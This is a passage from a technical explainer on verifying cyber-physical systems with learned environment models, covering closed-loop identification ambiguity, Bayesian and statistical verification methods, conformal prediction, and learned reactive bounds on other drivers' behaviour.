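# Separating the environment from the controller when verifying cyber-physical systems with learned models

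## The closed loop, the controller and the environment

In a cyber-physical system, software and physical processes interact over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) lists robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers as examples. Verifying such a system means checking, before people depend on it, that it meets a specification, which states precisely what the system must do or avoid. Designers can usually inspect their own software, but the environment is harder to describe because nobody has equations for how another driver will behave or what images a camera will record at dusk. One approach is to keep the software as it is, learn a model of the environment from recorded data, and verify the two together. The alternative is to learn or sample the behaviour of the whole system as one unit.

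An electronic thermostat reads the temperature of a room every minute, and its software decides how much power to send to the heater. The room then warms or cools, partly because of the heater and partly because of other influences, such as the weather or an open window. The thermostat reads the new temperature a minute later, so the software's output affects its next input. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. The software is the controller, the part that the designers choose and that turns observations into actions. Everything else in the loop is the environment, including the plant, which is the physical process under control (here, the air and walls of the room).

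One step of any such loop has three lines:

observation = h(state, scene)

action = π(observation)

next state = δ(state, action, disturbance)

The state is whatever the future depends on, such as the temperatures of the air and the walls. The scene covers other things that affect the reading, such as sunlight falling on the thermostat's casing. The open window is a disturbance. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

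next state = δ(state, π(h(state, scene)), disturbance),

and someone who records only temperatures sees only this composite.

The designers know the controller π, since it is a program or a neural network whose weights they can read, though a large network may be hard to analyse. They seldom know the rest of the system as well. Physics may supply part of δ, but they have to use measurements to determine the remainder of δ, the sensing function h and the range of likely disturbances. An environment model is a mathematical or learned stand-in for these parts, and connecting the real controller to it gives a surrogate system. Results proved or measured on the surrogate hold for the real system only to the extent that the model agrees with the real environment, which is called the model's fidelity.

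### Where to draw the line

A thermostat's designers choose its sensor but not what the sensor reads, so it could seem to belong to either the controller or the environment. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the controller the "agent" and assign to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. By that rule, the thermostat's sensor is part of the environment, as are a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware. The later cases of taxiing and emergency braking treat the camera the same way. Because the rule depends on what the agent can control, a sensor counts as environment even if the designers understand it perfectly.

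The boundary between controller and environment can also depend on the purpose. Sutton and Barto ask their readers where to draw it for driving, where the actions could be positions of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, twitches of the driver's muscles or choices of destination. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers may count the same pre-processing step as part of the agent or the environment, and that one theoretical analysis can then give different guarantees for the same problem. For verification, it is better to keep code that the designers wrote, such as a routine that crops an image, with the controller, because otherwise someone has to learn its behaviour from data instead of reading the source code. *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework, defines the environment as everything other than the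 system's components and assumes only that it can be simulated.

### What a verification result can establish

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to check. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. A typical property for aircraft, from Corso and colleagues, is that two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Because this property is about the planes' positions, checking the software alone cannot show whether it holds. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same point about learned controllers. Existing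 tools can check a single decision without an environment model, but a controller that passes at every step may still fail as small errors build up.

A one-variable loop is enough to show what kinds of result are on offer. Let x be a deviation that should stay near zero, with x⁺ for its value one step later, and let

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.5u + noise, u = −1.2x,

where the noise never exceeds 0.1 in size. Left alone, the deviation would grow by a tenth at every step. With the controller connected, the two lines combine to x⁺ = 0.5x + noise.

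A proof by reachable sets tracks every possible run at once. If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, it lies within ±0.6 after one step, ±0.4 after two and ±0.3 after three, and the bounds approach ±0.2. So x never leaves the interval from −1 to 1 as long as the noise stays within its limit. With a neural network in the loop, the exact set is usually infeasible to compute, so verifiers compute a larger set that encloses it. If the larger set avoids the forbidden region, so does the exact set, but if the larger set overlaps the region, the result is inconclusive. Marzari and colleagues note that such enclosures become looser as the number of steps grows.

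Falsification searches for a run that breaks the specification. If we tighten the specification so that x, starting from zero, must stay below 0.19 in size, random noise spread evenly over its range breaks this limit at any given step with a probability below one in a million. Thousands of random trials would therefore probably find no violation. But noise of +0.1 at every step breaks the limit on the fifth step, as x goes through 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and 0.19375. Corso and colleagues survey ways of guiding the search, most of which use a score for how close each run came to breaking the specification. Guidance helps a great deal here because pushing x in the same direction improves the score every time. However, a search that finds no violation, guided or not, does not prove that none exists.

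A statistical estimate instead measures how often failures happen. It needs a probability distribution over disturbances, taken from experts or data, and the failure probability is estimated as the share of sampled runs that break the specification. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This holds only if the distribution matches the real disturbances. In the example, if the real noise had leaned steadily to one side, the one-in-a-million event would have been common.

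### Why keep the two halves apart

One reason is visible in the small loop. The proof worked because it used the exact rule u = −1.2x, under which the controller always pushes against the deviation. Suppose the verifier had used only the fact that the size of u is at most 1.2 times the largest possible deviation. In the worst case, the two terms would then add instead of cancelling. The bound would be 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.8 after one step and 3.16 after two, so the proof would fail even though the loop is safe. A model that learns the whole loop from samples doesn't discard the rule in the same way, but it has to learn, with some error, a function that the designers could have supplied exactly.

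Modeling the environment separately also lets designers reuse the model when they change the controller. Designers revise controllers often, and a model of the whole loop describes only the version that was running when they collected the data. An environment model should work with any controller that takes the same observations and issues actions from the same set, but the next part of this section covers cases where it does not.

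Separating the environment from the controller also limits how pessimistic a worst-case analysis is. Corso and colleagues hold the controller and the environment's rules fixed and let an imagined adversary choose only the disturbances, so the worst case excludes anything the controller does not actually do. Writing the environment as a separate term also makes the assumptions explicit, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) observes. The environment model still has to allow the right amount of behaviour. Verifiers of hardware protocols and device drivers have long used environment models that allow more behaviour than is possible, which is safe and, in those settings, harmless. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to fail in rush-hour traffic, where a model that lets other cars do anything would produce too many spurious bug reports. Chen and Jiang write in *Environment Modeling During Model Checking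 of Cyber-Physical Systems* that users make environment models either too specific to capture real variety or so abstract that nobody can interpret the counterexamples.

Finally, separating the environment from the controller helps engineers work out which one caused a failure. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. The robot's model may lack information about slippery tiles, or a newly placed pallet may have blocked every route, in which case retraining won't help. The paper's tool, AIProbe, generates many layouts and tasks and gives each task to a search-based planner that can use the robot's actions but does not share its model. If the planner succeeds where the robot fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the robot.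 If the planner finds no safe route either, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment. This second conclusion is less certain because the planner searches only to a limited depth and could miss a route. The comparison is possible only because the simulated warehouse runs without the robot's controller. On a surrogate system, the environment model itself could also be at fault, so engineers need to replay any failure found there on the real system before rewriting the controller.

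### Two plants that look the same

All this assumes that someone has a model of the environment alone, but the data for learning one nearly always come from a system whose controller was running. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) lists the usual causes: the plant is unstable without its controller, the feedback cannot be switched off without damage, or, most commonly, the data come from the normal operation of a factory, a transport system or a heating system, where switching off would cost too much. In such closed-loop data, the actions depend on the observations, which can make it hard to learn how the plant itself behaves.

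Take the plant from before, and write it in general as x⁺ = a·x + b·u + noise with the controller u = −k·x. Then

x⁺ = (a − b·k)·x + noise.

The recorded states determine only the loop coefficient a − b·k. With k = 1.2, the plants (a, b) = (1.1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.25) have the same coefficient, since 1.1 − 0.6 and 0.8 − 0.3 both equal 0.5. Given the same noise, the two plants produce identical recordings of x and u, so no learning method can distinguish them from these recordings, however long they are.

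Without a controller, the first plant diverges and the second settles. Suppose the designers want a gentler controller, with k = 0.1, and test it on the learned model. The first plant then has the coefficient 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05 and diverges. The second has 0.8 − 0.025 = 0.775 and settles. If the real plant is the first and the learning method happened to return the second, the verifier will prove that the new controller is safe, using valid steps but starting from the wrong model.

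Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström worked out this problem in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976). In the notation used here, every plant of the form (a + γk, b + γ), for any number γ, fits the data equally well; the pair above corresponds to γ = −0.25. They add that knowing the controller's gain does not help; it still leaves one equation with two unknowns, a and b.

The same formula gives the size of the error. If a model is off by γ, its predicted loop coefficient for a new gain k′ is off by γ(k − k′). The error is zero when k′ = k, so the ambiguity does no harm when verifying the controller that produced the data. The error grows in proportion to the difference between the new gain and the old one, which matters because the purpose of a separate environment model is to verify new controllers.

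There are several ways to tell the two plants apart, and most involve changing something during recording. Running the loop for a while with k = 1.0 gives the first plant a coefficient of 0.6 and the second 0.55. For the first plant, the two gains give the equations a − 1.2b = 0.5 and a − b = 0.6, whose only solution is a = 1.1, b = 0.5. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, proves that in this example the solution is unique if and only if the two gains differ. For a plant with several inputs and outputs, Gustavsson and colleagues show that the number of controllers must be at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs, so a plant with two inputs and one measured output needs three. Engineers who log driving data can also vary the controller while they collect it.

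A unique solution may still be inaccurate. The gains 1.2 and 1.0 differ by only 0.2, so recovering b means dividing the difference between two estimated coefficients by 0.2, which multiplies the statistical error in that difference by five. The standard error of b is about 0.06 with 10,000 steps at each gain, but with 100 steps at each it rises to about 0.6, which is larger than b itself.

Adding a test signal r to the action works better. With u = −1.2x + r, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + b·r + noise, and b is now the coefficient of a signal that the experimenter generated and recorded. If r is as strong as the noise, the standard error of b falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 steps. However, the test signal also makes the state swing more widely, with a variance about a quarter larger for the first plant, and some operators of chemical plants or cars will not accept that.

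Sometimes the controller's form is enough to identify both a and b. If it acts on the previous measurement instead of the current one, so that u = −k times the last x, then x⁺ depends on two different recorded values, with coefficients a and −b·k, and both parameters can be recovered. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) treats the general case, in which identification without a probing signal depends on the controller having high enough order or delay relative to the plant, while a sufficiently rich probing signal ensures it regardless. Prior knowledge also helps. If physics fixes a at 1.1, a coefficient of 0.5 leaves only b = 0.5.

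One cannot tell from the data afterwards whether any of this was necessary. Gustavsson and colleagues prove this too, with an example in which a family of wrong models produces the same input and output as the true system. Holding back part of the recordings for validation, the standard precaution in machine learning, gives no protection, because the wrong models predict that part as well as the true system does. So writing the model in two parts, δ and π, separates the controller from the environment only if the experiment was run in a way that lets the data distinguish them.

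### Confident wrong answers

Feedback can also lead a method to a single wrong answer, which is in a sense worse than ambiguity, because someone who works through the equations can see ambiguity coming. In the thermostat example, someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room cools, and the controller turns the heater up. High heater power then appears in the recordings together with a cold room, so a method that only correlates the two will underestimate the heater's effect, or even conclude that the heater cools the room. The method attributes the effect of the disturbance, the open window, to the action the controller took in response.

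For a widely used method, spectral analysis, the damage has an exact form. The method estimates the plant's gain G at each frequency, meaning how strongly the output responds to an input at that frequency. Let R be the power of the test signal at that frequency and V the power of the disturbance as it shows up in the output. From the loop equations that Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, sets out, it follows that with the controller u = −k·x + r the estimate tends to

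(G·R − k·V) / (R + k²·V).

This estimate is a weighted average of the true gain G and −1/k, the inverse of the controller. For the plant (0.8, 0.25) at very low frequency, a constant input of 1 eventually raises the state by 1.25. With k = 1.2 and R equal to V, the estimate is 0.05/2.44, or about 0.02, so the plant appears to barely respond to its input. With no test signal, the estimate is −0.83, which is the inverse of the controller and contains no information about the plant. Gustavsson and colleagues warned of this outcome. More data do not help, because the estimate converges to these values.

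Other methods still work under feedback. The prediction-error method picks the model with the best one-step forecasts, and Enqvist states that it converges to the right plant if the data are informative and the model is flexible enough to describe the noise as well as the plant. The noise condition is easy to neglect. In the two-plant example the noise was independent at every step, so the current action could not depend on the current noise. Real disturbances linger, as the open window does, so an action that responds to the start of a disturbance is correlated with the rest of it. In the Linköping exercises, students fit models to 10,000 measurements from a closed loop. A model with the correct plant structure but no description of the noise is very different from the true system, while one that includes the noise is very close. Spectral analysis of the same data shows a peak that the true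 system does not have, with a narrow uncertainty band around it.

Gustavsson and colleagues compared experiments that let the output vary by the same amount and found that running without feedback was not inherently better. For a simple plant, the best experiment combined tight control with an added random signal.

A test signal can also correct the bias directly. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) splits the recorded input into an unknown feedback part and a known injected part. The injected part is independent of the noise, so it can be used as an instrument. The estimate then rests only on the variation that the injected part causes, which removes the bias that ordinary least squares can have. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) applies the approach to neural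 networks, learning a plant model from data that a known controller produced with an added excitation signal. It searches only among plant models that this controller stabilises. Both plants in the example above would pass that filter, so the excitation signal is still needed to tell them apart.

The same problem affects world models, which are learned environment models that predict observations, usually images. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that when the state almost fully determines the recorded actions, a model can predict accurately under the controller that made the recordings and still make much larger errors about what other actions would do. This is the same problem as with the pair of plants, with images in place of x. The theory covers only linear dynamics behind the images, but nothing suggests that richer dynamics would remove the problem. According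 to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026), a model's predictions about alternative actions can generally be trusted only if the recordings contain enough variety of action and no hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and what happened next. Videos of people at work, an increasingly popular source of training data, make both conditions hard to meet. Unlike the thermostat data, they also contain no record of the actions, so another model has to infer them from the images.

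## Two methods that do not separate controller from environment

To connect a known controller to a learned environment model, engineers need a well-designed experiment and then an analysis of both parts together. Two verification methods avoid that work. One proves safety against every input that could reach the plant, wherever the input comes from, so the proof doesn't use the controller's rule. The other runs the finished system many times and counts the failures, so it needs no model of either part.

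### A proof that covers every input

Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015), in *Data-driven and Model-based Verification*, ask how confident one can be that a partly known physical system meets a specification, given noisy measurements of it. They start with a family of linear models, one for each value of a parameter θ, and assume that one member of the family describes the system exactly. The satisfaction function f(θ) marks the safe members. It is 1 if model θ meets the specification for every allowed input and starting state, and 0 if some allowed input makes it fail. (If the model itself behaves randomly, f(θ) is the probability that it meets the specification.)

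The measurements come in through Bayes' rule. A prior p(θ) expresses how plausible each member was before the experiment, and the posterior expresses how plausible it is afterwards:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ)

The confidence that the system meets its specification is the posterior weight on the safe members:

confidence = ∫ f(θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

A confidence of 0.8 means that, given the prior and the data, there is an 80% probability that no allowed input can make the system fail. It does not mean that one run in five fails.

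This integral is usually hard to compute. Each value of θ poses a verification problem of its own, and there are infinitely many values. If the unknown is the coefficient a in x⁺ = a·x + u, for example, the state after five steps contains a to the fourth power, so neither the set of safe values nor the posterior has a simple form. Haesaert and colleagues get around this with orthonormal basis functions. A stable linear system's response to a brief pulse dies away, and one can write that response as a weighted sum of fixed standard responses. A few of these usually give a good approximation, and designers can choose them to suit what they already know, such as how fast the system settles. With two basis functions, the model is

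x⁺ = A·x + B·u, y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂,

where A and B are known and only the weights θ₁ and θ₂ are not.

Because the output y is now linear in the weights, Gaussian measurement noise gives a Gaussian posterior, cut off at the edges of the prior. For any one input sequence, a limit on y at a given step is a straight line in the plane of θ₁ and θ₂. Since y is also linear in the inputs, the worst case has each input at one end of its range. A finite number of lines is therefore enough for the infinitely many input sequences, and the safe set is a polygon. The confidence is the posterior probability that the weights lie inside this polygon, which can be found by numerical integration.

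In the case study, the input can take any value between −0.2 and 0.2 at each step, the system starts at rest, and the output must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for the next five steps. The prior is uniform over the square in which both weights lie between −10 and 10. The safe polygon fills a small part of that square, so the confidence before any measurement is 0.0165. The experimenters feed the system 200 random inputs and record its noisy output. When the true weights are (1, 0), the confidence rises to 0.779.

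That figure is modest for a system with a wide safety margin, since no allowed input can drive its output beyond about 0.30. The cause is measurement noise, which in this experiment is about six times as large as the signal. The noise leaves a standard error of about 0.43 on each weight, and the nearest edge of the safe polygon is only about 0.49 from the true weights.

Haesaert and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times for each of six true systems. The average confidence was 0.73 and 0.71 for the two systems whose output stays within 0.30, and 0.49 for the two whose output can reach 0.48. It was 0.34 and 0.35 for the last two, which are unsafe because some allowed input drives their output to 0.57. The average confidence therefore ranks the systems correctly. But confidence varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a single experiment can easily give an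 unsafe system higher confidence than a safe one.

The method also extends to specifications without a time limit. For these, the verifier computes a set that the state can never leave, rather than follow the state for a fixed number of steps. In the case study, the confidence levelled off quickly as the horizon grew. But the number of lines may grow with the horizon, and Haesaert and colleagues say their implementation may not scale to very large models.

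### One input for commands and disturbances

In *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (2020), Chen, Dathathri and colleagues verify a known controller against learned bounds on another driver's behaviour. They criticise Haesaert and colleagues' approach for not dividing the system into a controller and an uncontrolled environment, and for handling only linear systems whose dynamics do not change over time. The objection about linearity is fair, and Haesaert and colleagues list models built from linear pieces as future work.

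The criticism that Haesaert and colleagues do not separate the controller from the environment is only half right. They learn a model of the plant, to which other people could connect a controller, and they avoid the problems of closed-loop data because the inputs in their experiment are independent of the noise. However, their analysis does not include a controller. They let the input range over a bounded set, which they say covers controller commands, disturbances and modelling errors. A positive verdict therefore holds for any controller whose commands stay within the set, but it cannot be used to tell a good controller from a bad one.

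A small example shows how much this can cost. Take a plant with

x⁺ = 0.9x + u + d,

where the command u never exceeds 1 in size, the disturbance d never exceeds 0.2, and x starts at 0. If we lump u and d together, we get one input of size up to 1.2. When it pushes the same way at every step, x goes through 1.2, 2.28 and 3.25 and approaches 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12. Now suppose we use the fact that the controller is u = −0.5x. The loop becomes x⁺ = 0.4x + d, and in the worst case x goes through 0.2, 0.28 and 0.31 and approaches 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3. If the specification requires |x| ≤ 1, the proof succeeds with the controller included. With the inputs lumped together, it fails at the first step.

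A tighter bound on the commands doesn't help enough. In the closed loop, x stays within 1/3, so u stays within 1/6. Replacing the command bound of 1 with 1/6 lowers the lumped bound from 12 to about 3.7. Even if every command were zero, the bound would still be 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The system stays within the limit only because the controller's commands oppose the deviation, and a bound on their size doesn't capture their direction.

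The lumped proof is useful for a different purpose. If the limit were 15, the proof would cover a controller with a software fault, one that an attacker had taken over, and every future update that respects the bound on u. Engineers want this kind of guarantee for a tank that must not overflow even if its pump sticks on. But many controllers exist because the plant is unsafe under arbitrary commands.

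Haesaert and colleagues' framework could include the controller. If we set u = −k·y + d in their model, the unknown weights feed back into the state, and the highest power of θ in the output rises by one with each step. The safe set is then generally no longer a polygon, so the simple calculation no longer works. Lumping the inputs together is therefore partly a way to keep the computation easy.

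### Counting failures in whole runs

A verifier can also treat the controller and the environment as one unit and estimate its failure rate from complete runs, sampled under the conditions of use.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 runs without a failure support a failure rate under 1% with 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the general bound at this confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The bound is 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8% after 50. If some runs fail, the verifier can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest failure rate that the observed count does not rule out at the chosen confidence.

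A count of failures ignores how close the other runs came to failing. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe a technique that uses this information. The verifier gives each run a score, such as its smallest safety margin with the sign reversed, so that higher scores are worse. They sort the scores of n runs from best to worst and take the one at rank

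⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new run will score no worse than this with probability at least 1 − α. The reason is that if all n + 1 runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the new run is equally likely to land at any rank among them. With n = 100 and α = 5%, the rank is ⌈95.95⌉ = 96, so four of the recorded runs may be worse than the reported score.

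Lindemann and colleagues apply this to a simulated cart that balances a pole. A neural network controls the cart and can only push it left or right. The pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright, and the cart within 4.5 units of the centre, for 228 steps. With 100 runs and α = 5%, the score at rank 96 averaged −0.113 over 500 repetitions. With 95% probability, a new run therefore keeps a margin of about 0.113, which means the pole stays within about 0.087 radians of upright. Using 500 runs instead of 100 gave almost the same margin.

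The 95% is an average over the recorded runs as well as the new one. If the recorded runs are unusually good, the bound will be too optimistic, and more than 5% of new runs will break it. This is why the two calculations seem to need different amounts of data. For α = 1%, the rank formula gives a usable answer from 99 runs, while the zero-failure argument needs 299. But with 99 runs there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the bound covers fewer than 99% of future runs. To bring that chance below 5%, the verifier again needs 299 runs.

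### When no environment model can be wrong

Sampling whole runs requires no environment model, so it avoids errors from a wrong one. If the runs take place on the real system, the data already include the effects of the camera's quirks, the habits of other drivers and the nonlinearity of the plant, so nobody has to describe them. Closed-loop data can mislead someone trying to learn the plant, but they are the data this method needs. The method also doesn't need to distinguish between two plants that produce identical recordings under one controller, because both fail equally often under that controller.

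The number of runs also does not depend on how complicated the system is. A record of 299 runs without a failure supports the same claim about a thermostat as about a car. The controller can be as opaque as the environment. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) designed the tests in *CORE-RL* for controllers that a vendor supplies only as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer of such a controller cannot inspect its weights and so cannot use methods that need them.

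However, real runs are expensive. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), evaluations of robots that handle objects are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, 10 trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%, and 60 trials that it is below 4.9%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that graded scores cut the number of hardware trials needed to compare two controllers by about 45%. *Physical AI* warns that trials which share a setup or an operator may be correlated, in which case the formulas above are too optimistic.

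When failures are rare, testing requires an infeasible amount of driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a RAND Corporation study which found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

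Verifiers therefore often sample in simulation, and a simulator is an environment model that can be wrong. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained neural controllers for a four-rotor drone and required them to pass a check in simulation supporting, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most 1%. Controllers from the first stage of training then failed to complete a course of waypoints in a second, more detailed simulator. The change of simulator may not be the cause, since these controllers had passed only for a small region of starting states, but in either case the 1% figure did not apply to the new test. The final controllers, which had passed for a much larger region, completed the course in the second simulator and on a real drone.

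Some methods combine real and simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) adds many simulated runs to a small number of real ones, aiming to keep the conclusions about real performance valid. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes one such method that needs up to a quarter fewer hardware trials when real and simulated outcomes are strongly correlated, but no fewer when they are nearly unrelated.

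### One controller under one set of conditions

GS and colleagues' own experiments, which they ran in simulation, show how narrowly a failure rate applies. In one task a robot has to reach a goal while keeping its penalties for unsafe behaviour within a budget, and a run counts as a failure if the robot does either badly. They tested four controllers with 10,000 runs for each noise setting. Two came from the standard training algorithms PPO and TRPO, and two from versions, marked "Lag", that also penalise unsafe behaviour during training. A controller passes if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. These are the observed failure rates, with Gaussian noise scaled to a tenth of each signal's range:

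| Controller | No noise | Noise on actions | Noise on actions and observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 10.4% | 47.9% |
| PPO-Lag | 7.8% | 8.1% | 78.7% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 11.8% | 37.9% |
| TRPO-Lag | 2.9% | 3.0% | 68.2% |

Without noise, only TRPO-Lag passes, with a bound of 3.3%. It also passes with noise on its actions. When noise affects its observations as well, it fails in more than two-thirds of runs, and the two controllers with safety training become the worst of the four. The noise distribution also matters. With uniform instead of Gaussian noise, TRPO-Lag fails in 48% of runs. The 3.3% bound was correct for the conditions in which GS and colleagues measured it, but it is not useful to a buyer whose sensors are noisy.

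A failure rate also doesn't show which half of the loop to fix. In a second task, with a simulated car, GS and colleagues disturbed the actions and the observations separately. For the PPO controller, noise on the actions alone left the failure rate at about 20%, while half as much noise on the observations alone raised it to about 75%. The problem therefore lies in the observations the controller receives, or in how badly it handles errors in them. They could find this out only because they could intervene at the connection between the controller and the environment, which is impossible with only a list of passed and failed runs.

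### Starting again after every change

Designers have to collect the evidence again whenever they change the controller, even slightly. *Physical AI* points out that changing the control rate or the length of the observation history alters the system under evaluation. Curcio and colleagues repeat their statistical check from scratch whenever they retrain a controller that failed it, and claim the guarantee only for the final version that passes.

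Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. A controller whose failure rate is just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test by luck. If designers submit twenty such controllers, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, they would have to make each test stricter. GS and colleagues apply a correction of this kind across their noise settings.

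Old runs can also mislead because other people react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a tube around it. Conformal prediction sets the tube's radius from past prediction errors. If engineers then make the car accelerate harder, the pedestrian may decide differently about crossing, and the past errors no longer apply. Recomputing the radius from new errors changes the car's behavior again, so engineers can't settle either the radius or the controller first. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift.

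Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They first run the car with a radius large enough to be safe, say 2 metres, and use the observed errors to calculate a radius that is valid for the current controller. Before switching to an updated controller, they add an allowance for how far the pedestrian's path could shift in response. They bound that shift by multiplying the size of the change in the car's commands by a constant β. The guarantee then holds for the updated controller from its first run, and they use data from the new runs for the next update. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to teams of agents.

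The allowance is small for small updates but can be too large to be useful for large ones. If a difference in the pedestrian's state could grow by 10% at each step, it could grow by a factor of 117 over 50 steps, and β would have to allow for that. Calculating β requires limits on how the car moves and on how strongly the pedestrian's next position and speed can depend on the current ones and on what the car does. Past prediction errors alone do not provide those limits. So to reuse a statistical result for a new controller, the verifier needs to know something about how the environment responds, separately from the controller that produced the data.

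## Verifying a lane change with learned bounds on the other driver

Sometimes a limit on what another driver will do is all that a verifier needs to know about the environment. Chen and colleagues begin with two cars that approach an intersection at right angles. Both are at distance s from the intersection, which is b wide. The controlled car drives at a constant speed v, and the other car never exceeds a speed u. They cannot collide if the controlled car leaves the intersection before the other car could reach it, which means

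(s + b)/v < s/u.

(The paper prints this inequality with u and v swapped.) If s = 50 m, b = 10 m and v = 12 m/s, the controlled car is clear after 5 seconds, so any limit u below 10 m/s is enough to prove the crossing safe. The verifier doesn't have to predict whether the other driver will brake. A limit of 15 m/s would be easier to justify, but it is too high to prove this crossing safe.

Verifying a lane change requires a limit on the other driver's acceleration that depends on the situation. Suppose an automated car merges in front of a human driver travelling at the same speed, the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds, and the cars' centres must stay at least 5 m apart. If the human driver accelerates at a m/s² throughout, the distance between the cars shrinks by ½·a·4² = 8a metres. Drivers who see a car merging 15 m ahead might never exceed 1 m/s², while drivers with 60 m of free road might reach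 3 m/s². A fixed limit of 1 m/s² would therefore be wrong at 60 m. With a fixed limit of 3 m/s², we couldn't prove the merge at 15 m safe, because the distance could shrink by 24 m. A limit that varies with the distance holds in both situations and lets us prove both merges safe. Chen and colleagues call this a reactive bound and learn it from recordings.

### The implication and the loop

Let x be the state of the two cars and d the environment's action at one moment, here the human driver's acceleration. Chen and colleagues want to show that

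dynamics ∧ initial condition ∧ controller ∧ environment assumption ⇒ specification,

where ∧ means "and". Every run that satisfies all four conditions on the left must also satisfy the specification. The designers know the controller and choose the initial condition, and physics supplies the dynamics, so only the environment assumption has to be learned. Without it the implication usually fails, since a driver who may do anything can cause a crash. An assumption that forbids too much would make the implication easy to show but false of real drivers.

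The assumption takes the form "at every moment, h(x, d) ≥ 0", so in state x the environment may choose any action in the set {d : h(x, d) ≥ 0}. A loop learns the function h:

1. Start with physical limits only, such as the strongest acceleration a car can produce.
2. Connect the fixed controller to an environment that may do anything within the current bound, and let the falsification tool S-TaLiRo search for runs that break the specification.
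3. Cut the failing runs into snapshots (x, d) and label them negative. Label snapshots of recorded real behaviour positive.
4. Fit a new h to the labelled snapshots and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the search finds no failing run or after a maximum number of rounds. Most moments of a failing run are harmless, so Chen and colleagues label only some of its snapshots negative. They pick these using rules they call ad hoc, based on quantities such as the distance between two robots or the lateral position of a car.

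Because h evaluates each moment separately, the bound cannot express patterns over time. For example, it allows a driver to accelerate at the maximum for ten seconds, even if no real driver would do so. The search may therefore report failures that no driver would cause, which makes the analysis more pessimistic but not less safe.

### Keeping every recorded action inside

If the classifier in step 4 leaves a negative snapshot inside the bound, the search finds another failing run and the loop continues. Leaving a real action outside the bound is much more serious, because the search will never try that action and the controller may pass even though real drivers can make it fail.

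Chen and colleagues therefore modify a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two sets of points with a flat boundary. It describes each snapshot by p features, which are numbers calculated from x and d, and sets

h = w₁φ₁ + … + w_pφ_p + c,

where φ₁ to φ_p are the features. The fit chooses the weights w and the offset c to make a weighted sum of h over all snapshots as small as possible, on the condition that h is at least 0 at every positive snapshot. (The length of the weight vector may not exceed 1, since otherwise the sum could fall without limit.) Making h small draws the boundary in around the real data and pushes the negative snapshots out.

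If the two aims conflict, the real data take priority. Suppose the controller crashes whenever the other driver accelerates at 2 m/s² from 15 m behind, and the recordings include a driver who did that. No refit can exclude this action, so a good enough search will keep finding the crash until the loop runs out of rounds. The recordings therefore prevent the loop from hiding a controller's faults by ruling out actions that drivers actually took.

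One flat boundary is often too crude, so the method can fit several in turn, each focused on the negative snapshots that the previous one did not clearly exclude. An action must then satisfy all of them. The method can also split the states into two regions with different boundaries and adjust the dividing line by gradient descent.

### How often a new action falls outside

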